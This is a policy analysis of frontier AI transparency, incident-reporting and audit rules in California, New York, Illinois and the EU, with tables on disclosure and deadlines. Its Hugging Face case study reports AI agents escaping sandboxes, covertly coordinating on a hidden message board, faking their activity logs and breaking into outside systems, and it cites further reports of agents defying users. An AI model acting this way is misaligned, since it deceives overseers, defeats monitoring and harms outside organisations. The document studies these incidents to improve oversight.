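New York's office has the most power to improve the summaries. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office can add reporting or publication requirements by rule, so it could specify what the summaries must contain without new legislation. Starting in 2028, it must also produce an annual report, which may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and so could give the public an overall picture of internal use. Illinois has a similar provision starting in 2029, but California's annual digest covers only incidents.

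The Illinois General Assembly's act requires a framework from 2028 but sets no separate start date for summaries. Developers will probably have to provide summaries once the act takes effect in January 2027, a year before the framework requirement begins. Audits start later and cover the whole section containing both requirements, so an auditor will be the first outsider with a legal right to compare a summary with the assessment it is based on.

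Under the EU's Code, developers must report more detail about internal use, but usually later. According to Charnock and colleagues, a Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the developer sends this report when the model reaches the EU market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office may have to rely on what the developer reports about its other models.

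### Four categories of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for what companies should disclose. It covers every model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use the model. This is sensible because a released model may have wider permissions and weaker safeguards inside the company than outside it. They sort 15 example disclosures into four categories.

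Disclosures about *capabilities* would cover how the internal models relate to the public ones, where their abilities differ, how they score on a few benchmarks of AI research and engineering, and what share of the company's internal computing they use. Outsiders could then see how risky the models might be and how fast they were improving. But rivals might learn of a new training run long before release, or respond to a shift in computing use by speeding up their internal research. The paper suggests publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving regulators the rest. The comparison with public models is probably more useful than the scores, since the paper acknowledges that the best models may be close to the maximum score on the benchmarks it recommends.

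For *usage*, a company would report what tasks the models do, whether they work unsupervised for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These facts help outsiders estimate how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed. They could also expose a company's working methods or attract criticism if supervision is weak. High-level summaries would protect the working methods. As the paper concedes, nothing can stop a regulator from finding the practices alarming, but that possibility is one of the main reasons to report them.

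*Safety mitigations* include monitoring, human approval and the company's attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Outside scrutiny can improve these directly. The paper cites David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This category is also the most dangerous to publish, because a thief, or the model itself, could use a description of the monitors to evade them. The paper therefore distinguishes training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe in public, from the specific safeguards that catch violations.

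The last category, *governance*, covers banned uses, rules for staff, who has access, what the company does when it sees worrying behaviour and how often it reviews all this. Disclosing this helps outsiders judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful model. One danger is that a company will use a rival's weaker rules to excuse its own. Another is that it will avoid investigating problems it would then have to disclose. The second danger is more serious under SB 53, because a company only has to report if it has made an assessment.

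The paper recommends that reports give priority to four items: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, how internal models differ from public ones, the safety measures in place, and the extent of human review of the training pipeline. It proposes a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, rather than a chapter in the next system card. It argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a record that regulators can use later. That seems optimistic for confidential summaries, which nobody outside the state office can compare with a company's public claims. The paper accepts that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports without access to the models.

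### A draft quarterly summary

The outline below combines their proposals with Anthropic's measures and fills the gap left by the words "any assessment".

| Heading | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any internal model is much more capable than the best released one, and in which fields | Public | Governments and security teams can prepare, and a statement without scores gives rivals little help |
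| Names, versions and dates of first internal use | Regulator only | Officials can match summaries to incidents, but rivals could infer launch plans |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests, with their conditions | Regulator only | Officials need them to judge the company's conclusions, but thieves could learn which weights to target |
| Kinds of work the models do and the share that AI leads, with the method and range | Public | Anthropic already publishes similar figures |
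| Permissions, and the longest time agents work without a human check | Regulator only | They indicate how far a mistake could spread, but also which accounts an intruder should seek |
| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Regulator only | A low figure would expose a weakness before the company could correct it |
| Share of agent activity that monitors check, flag and block, and that people review | Public | Totals reveal whether oversight is keeping up without explaining how to evade it |
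| How the monitors work, and their known weaknesses | Auditor only | An auditor can study them on the premises, so no copy needs to leave the company |
| Banned uses, and who may approve exceptions | Public | Employees and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its rules |
| Number and roles of staff with access | Regulator only | This bears on misuse by insiders, but would help spies choose whom to approach |
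| Assessments made, postponed or omitted, and why | Regulator only | A company that assessed nothing would have to explain itself |
| Overall judgement of catastrophic risk, and what would change it | Public | The ban on misleading statements applies to it, and readers can compare it with later events |
| Logs and calculations behind the figures | Auditor only | They are too bulky for a small state office and full of research secrets |

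The public part could be short. With invented figures, it might begin like this:

> One model we use internally is much better at finding software flaws than our best released model. AI led 30% of our research tasks this quarter (likely range 20% to 40%), up from 22%. Monitors checked 98% of agents' actions. Staff read one in every 2,000 transcripts that the monitors flagged.

No current law requires all of this, but a company could adopt the format voluntarily, and New York could impose much of it by rule. The auditor entries would be of little use without an auditor, and only Illinois will require one.

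### Developers' objections

METR's work at Anthropic illustrates that the concern about trade secrets is genuine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. In a companion review of Anthropic's risk report, it could also write that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. The episode supports giving sensitive evidence to a trusted outsider rather than withholding it from everyone. But the public has to trust METR's interpretation, even though METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several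 ways.

An office that holds summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target for spies, even if each summary contained little. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that these reports could contain information that threatens public safety, and told the office to limit access. Companies could also send the office only conclusions and totals, and keep technical descriptions of safeguards at the company for an auditor to inspect. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because even a list of unreleased models is useful to a thief.

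Developers can also object that reporting would show rivals what is possible. A laboratory that knows a result is achievable can invest in it with more confidence, even if it doesn't know how another company did it. If a company reported that AI now leads much of its research, its competitors would probably automate theirs faster. Charnock and colleagues share this concern about data on computing power, and would give such figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

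The objection is weaker for broad statements, because the companies already publish such statements when it suits them. Anthropic published the 26% figure and let one of its mathematicians present the Riemann proof. OpenAI gave early notice that Astra might be Critical. Rivals learned from each announcement that the achievement was possible. Requiring such statements every quarter would add the less flattering ones while giving up little secrecy. The developers have the better argument about detailed test results and research methods, which belong in a confidential report.

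## Deciding which incidents to report, to whom and how fast

Quarterly summaries are too slow when a model is causing trouble. The three state laws therefore require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident within days. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar duty for "serious incidents". But the state laws define critical safety incidents narrowly, and California officials say the definition did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

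### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of incident. A developer has to report an event only if it meets the test for at least one of them.

*Access to the weights.* This category covers cases where someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation and death or bodily injury results. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category unless it led to death or injury.

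An incident counts as catastrophic harm if harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that the catastrophe must have happened, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature excluded falls in share value from that damage. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm from the same sort of event is enough, because this part of the definition gives no figure, but officials do not seem to read it that way.

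A *loss of control* incident occurs when a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control. Injury to one person is enough, but property damage alone qualifies only if it is large enough to count as catastrophic.

*Deception of the developer* is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations is sensible in principle, because developers often test whether a model will deceive them, and reporting every time one did would swamp officials and discourage testing.

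SB 53's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do, also counting theft of model weights that leads to property damage. The broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not extend the duty to report.

New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of incident in almost identical words. Checking the statutes is safer than relying on summaries. Levi and colleagues, for example, put New York's threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people, but the final text sets it at more than 50. Summaries of the Illinois law also give different impressions of when its duties begin. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* emphasises that many obligations start in 2028, while another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says that most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The text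 from the Illinois General Assembly does not postpone incident reports, so developers will have to make them from January 2027.

### Contents, recipients and deadlines

A California incident report can be short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can use the same channel, so a company attacked by an AI agent could file its own report. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

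The EU asks for more. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the first report to cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days after that, it must send a final report that also analyzes the root cause, including which safeguards failed. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

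| Regime | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
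| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that it poses this risk | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | As above | As above |
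| EU Code | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above | As above |

As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out, a developer that has given the police the 24-hour warning must still file the ordinary report with the state office within 72 hours.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. SB 53 does not say whether a company has "discovered" an incident when it strongly suspects one or only when it is sure. Governor Hochul at first proposed the Californian approach for New York. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators then won the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. Under that test, a company cannot delay reporting by putting off its own conclusion. The EU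 duty also covers suspected involvement, if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

None of the state laws specifies whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. An engineer may see something alarming weeks before anyone in the legal department hears of it. A developer should therefore choose in advance who decides whether to report an incident, and count the reporting period from the engineer's first report.

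### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran many of their tasks in isolated environments meant to keep the AI agents from reaching the internet or one another. The agents found ways to reach both and began leaving messages for each other on an internal system. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

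A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to the agents' message board, but the staff on call decided that the ongoing evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. The team repaired the affected system, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

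The agents soon rebuilt their message board. They were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and some looked for the answers elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, and over the next day spread through its systems, taking credentials and a limited amount of private data. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing the outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

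Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, when agents were deep inside the company's research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff traced the attack to the company's agents, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

### Testing the case under each law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody was injured, so the hack did not meet the tests for access to the weights or loss of control. It was a cyberattack without human oversight, the type of event the law covers, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

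Whether the incident meets the deception test is much less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The agents had also begun to evade their restrictions during training, which is not an evaluation.

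It is less certain that the agents' conduct was deceptive. Getting around a barrier does not necessarily involve deceiving the person who built it, and a hidden message board may or may not count as deception. But Mission Local reports that the outside investigators found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deceptive. Whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

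Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings, so the state's answer may have been based on incomplete facts. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That fairly describes the law's purpose but does not settle how the deception test applies to faked logs. A developer in the same position would be wise to file a report, since it is confidential and only a few lines long.

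The New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force, would have produced the same result because they copy California's definition, including the exception for evaluations. Their only advantage in this case is that they require faster reporting.

The EU Code probably did require OpenAI to report the incident. It lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a company must report within five days, with no exception for evaluations. The main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, which the AI Act may not cover. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could not easily argue that these agents don't count because Sol was running without its usual safeguards, since the Code generally treats versions with few or no safeguards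 as part of the same model.

OpenAI might still argue that the breach was not serious enough to report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident, which prevails over the Code's wording, focuses on deaths, damage to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and violated rights. In any case, the Commission could not yet enforce the duty in July, although the rules had applied to new models since August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's inquiries into the incident continue.

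The table gives the deadline each law would have set if the event was reportable, counted either from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, or from the alert on 27 June.

| Law | Was a report due? | Deadline from 20 July | Deadline from 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Officially no; arguable under the deception test | 4 August | 12 July |
| New York and Illinois, if in force | As in California | 23 July | 30 June |
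| EU Code | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol's part | 25 July | 2 July, if a breach of OpenAI's own systems counts |

By 12 July, the agents were already spreading through Hugging Face's systems. A report on 30 June would have reached officials 11 days before the break-in. But to send it, someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise the June alert as a possible critical safety incident, and the staff on call did not even stop the test.

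Even a 72-hour deadline is too long to stop an attack in progress, since the agents took only about a day to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to credentials across four regions. Only the developer can react that quickly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

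### What came out without a legal duty

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from documents that no state law required. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and described an even more capable, unreleased model. A week later it added that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company's 37-page technical account, published on 26 August. A Californian incident report would have given officials far less information and would have given the public none.

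Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In some of these cases the models had got into outside organisations' live systems without permission. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The timing suggests that one disclosure may have made the next easier, but OpenAI spoke only after its victim had made the attack public.

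Earlier incidents took longer to emerge. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. In October, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The public therefore learned of many of these cases more than three months after they happened.

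Australia's government had a similar wait, hearing only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Shorter deadlines would not solve the notification problem in the Medicare case. The state laws and the EU Code direct incident reports to regulators, and their reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the organisation that its model has attacked. OpenAI could have reported the breach to California's government within a day without telling Australia's. Data-breach laws may fill part of this gap, but they usually put the duty to report on the organisation that lost the data, which may not know about the breach.

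OpenAI also let outsiders conduct a limited investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent a total of six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the first warnings in May and the final week, when the agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own network.

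The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But Mission Local reports that they had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the report but said that it left open what OpenAI knew and when. A regulator would need those facts to decide whether an incident report was late.

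### Proposed repairs

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended to the development stage. It defined the serious incidents developers would have to monitor for as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

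This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" suggests that a developer would not have to wait for actual harm. It might not cover an agent that hijacks a website without touching confidential information. It would also leave out the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which were the best early warning of what followed. The Next Web describes the request as one for a duty to monitor. Unless legislators also changed what counts as a critical safety incident, the new monitoring could turn up incidents that developers had no duty to report to the state.

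The amendment seems to have made no progress in 2026. OpenAI requested it in the last days of the legislative session, and neither Governor Newsom's office nor Senator Wiener's answered Politico's questions about it. On 9 September, after the session had ended, Mission Local reported that the company was still calling for a stronger SB 53, and it mentioned no amendment. Newsom's spokesperson defended the existing law, saying that it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

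The federal government has relied on warnings so far. In October, the leaders of President Trump's new task force on AI told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force builds on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, and its 120-day period to settle the government's approach ends around 12 February 2027. Until a binding rule exists, a company that ignores the warning risks displeasing the administration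 but does not break any reporting law.

A federal system could eventually replace some state reports. Each of the three states can accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, so a simple early-warning system would not qualify. The New York State Senate's text requires developers that choose the federal option to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them.

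METR wants independent investigators to establish the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would determine, among other things, which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Their work would add the most where voluntary disclosure is weakest, provided the developer could not set the dates or rule out questions about its own conduct.

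The most useful change to the state laws would be to add a fifth kind of incident, in which a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. The definition should not require injury or deception, and it should apply during evaluations, because the victim suffers the same intrusion either way. The developer should have to tell the victim as well as the state. New York's office can already require more information after a critical safety incident, but it is doubtful that it could use that power to widen the legislature's definition.

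### Near misses and over-reporting

The EU Code describes a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Companies do not have to report near misses separately, and mention them only as background when reporting a serious incident that seems connected. In the state laws, the deception test comes closest to covering near misses.

Aviation offers the best-known argument for doing more. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood its clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it for the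 aviation regulator, removes identifying details from the reports and circulates the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

In May 2026, METR published a report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. The METR report shows that companies will share such cases with an outsider they trust, but competitors cannot rely on occasional studies to learn in time that their own agents may be about to do the same thing.

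The aviation model would need some changes. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but so few companies develop frontier models that readers could often guess which one a report described. Protection from state penalties would also be a weaker incentive for an AI company than for a pilot, because the company might still face lawsuits from the organisations its agents had attacked.

The main objection to near-miss reporting is that trivial cases would overwhelm officials. This happened to some extent after Europe introduced a 72-hour deadline in 2018 for reporting personal data breaches. That September, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, said the office was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they did not need to report. He also complained that some companies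 reported everything just to be safe.

The number of reports could be far larger with AI agents. If each of the roughly 21,000 actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August counted as a near miss, a single company would file almost 700 reports a day, most of them about safeguards that had worked. If only the transcripts that reached a human reviewer counted, it would file around 50 a week, and many of those transcripts would probably be harmless.

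A workable rule would therefore depend on whether a safeguard failed. A developer would report a case individually if a model got past a control and then either reached a system it had no permission to use or hid what it was doing. It would report blocked actions only as totals, perhaps with its quarterly summary. OpenAI's agents met the first condition in May, when they got onto the internet from environments that were supposed to prevent it. A report then might not have changed OpenAI's decisions, since some of its staff already knew, but it could have prompted Anthropic and Meta to check their test environments two months before they announced escapes of their own.

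## Hiring, conducting and judging third-party audits

Developers write their own incident reports, system cards and quarterly summaries, so readers cannot tell from these documents whether a developer left out anything important. An outsider with access to the developer's internal records has a better chance of finding out. Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Anthropic already has six outside evaluators working in its offices. These arrangements involve several different kinds of work, all of which people call auditing.

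### Testing, compliance and argument

A developer might claim that its new model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. An outside laboratory could *test the model*, for instance with a trial like those Anthropic ran on Mythos. An auditor could *check compliance* by verifying that the company ran the tests its framework promises, on the right version and before the promised date. A reviewer could *judge the argument* by asking whether the results, together with everything else the company knows, support the claim.

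These can have different outcomes. A company may keep every promise in its framework and still be wrong about the danger because the promised tests were too easy. A reviewer may also accept every test result but think the company drew too confident a conclusion from them.

Each kind of audit also needs different expertise. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires specialists in each area, such as biologists and hackers. Checking compliance mostly means comparing a developer's promises with its records, which a good accounting firm could learn to do. Judging a safety argument requires people who know how models fail and how test results can be misleading, and many of them work for the developers.

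| Rule or agreement | Outside testing | Outside check of compliance | Outside review of the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois | As in California | Required every year from 2028 | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | Left to the AI Office | Left to the AI Office |
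| White House accord | Companies promise to hire an "external auditor" without defining the job | As left | As left |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

None of the state laws requires anyone to judge the safety argument, although that comes closest to answering whether a model is dangerous.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The duty to hire an auditor every year begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes large on 1 January 2029, so its duty begins on 1 April 2029. The text from the Illinois General Assembly sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Because the duty to have a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, an auditor who started that month would have very little conduct to examine. The first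 reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

*Scope.* The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported all its incidents, which outsiders would especially like to know. The auditor can still examine incident handling indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The gap may be an oversight, because the act allows federal rules to replace its own only if they include audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent" to the state's.

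The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The state does not license auditors or approve the company's choice. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from accounting, which has such standards, but nobody has written an equivalent for AI safety.

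A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does. The act also does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer, or stop the auditor from taking a job there afterwards.

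The auditor is entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Because "materials" suggests documents and data, a developer could argue that it does not have to let the auditor interview engineers or run tests on a model. An auditor would be wise to settle this in the contract before starting.

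*Standard.* The auditor must describe whether the company has "substantially complied", a term the act also leaves undefined. The developer that promised two weeks of outside testing for every new model, but gave one model nine days, may have kept its other promises. In that case, an auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance overall and list the short test as a material deviation. A stricter auditor might decide that the test was important enough for its shortening to outweigh the promises kept.

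The auditor must report what happened in each material deviation and why, and recommend any improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real power. It must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and kinds of information they used. The lead auditor signs the report.

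Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, so an audit report that discloses a deviation may lead to a legal case against the client who paid for it.

A company can make the audit much easier by keeping evidence for each promise from the start. If it promised outside testing, the evidence might be the testing laboratory's contract, the log showing when the laboratory gained and lost access, the exact model version it received and its original report. Some of this is hard to reconstruct a year later, especially if the company has deleted that version.

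### Rules in Europe, Washington and Sacramento

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

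The exception for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The AI Office should ask to see the offer as well as the company's statement that nobody accepted it. The Code does not require a private audit of compliance, since the Commission supervises compliance itself and may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

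The White House has moved faster than the states, but on a voluntary basis. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its accord in September 2026, and on 3 December the administration published dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
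| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors might apply. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list also contains no promise to publish their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the original pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a company might think a contract with a testing laboratory was enough. A signatory that wants its auditor to be useful later could choose one that meets the Illinois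 conditions and ask it for a trial audit in 2027.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session deal with auditors. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state designate private bodies, which its supporters call independent verification organisations, to check AI systems against safety standards. Certification would be voluntary. The original bill gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection would give developers a strong reason to apply, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, and it might make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

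AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help companies and journalists identify an auditor and check whether anyone has complained about them. It would not show whether the auditor is competent, and the bill would not by itself require frontier developers to be audited.

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn. He describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Such a clause matters greatly for auditing because the Illinois act accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent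 audits, but Congress could override the act without meeting that condition. A more modest Senate proposal from 2024, the VET AI Act, would have had the federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, which auditors could use whichever law they work under.

### How much an audit can rule out

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, which do or might do such audits and so have some interest in there being more of them.

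| Level | How the auditors work | What a clean result means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and look mainly at a particular system | The system seems to be as described, if the company was honest and complete | The best of current practice; proposed as the minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider the company as a whole | A misleading selection of evidence is less likely | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
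| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Confidence is higher, but not complete | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They check the full range of systems, processes and risks in ways designed to withstand deception | The company has not deceived them about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

A company might claim that it has no internal model more dangerous than the ones it has disclosed. An auditor at the lowest level can confirm that the company's list of models is consistent with the other documents it supplied. At the next level, the auditor could compare the list with interviews and records of computing use, and would have a fair chance of noticing a large amount of computing power that no listed model explained. Only at the highest level could the auditor rule out that managers had hidden a model and altered the records.

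Higher levels also take more time. The lowest level is an examination of one system over a limited period, and the highest would involve continuous checking. The paper proposes that access also increase with the level, to include the inner workings of models, training processes, computing records, governance records and interviews with staff. It also proposes that every finding state the conditions on which it depends and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a company might change a model's safeguards a week after the auditor leaves, and an ordinary report would not show that it was out of date.

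Recent outside studies were short by the standards of financial auditing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, assessed four companies over a one-month period. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks. None of these studies lasted long enough to follow a model from the start of training to release.

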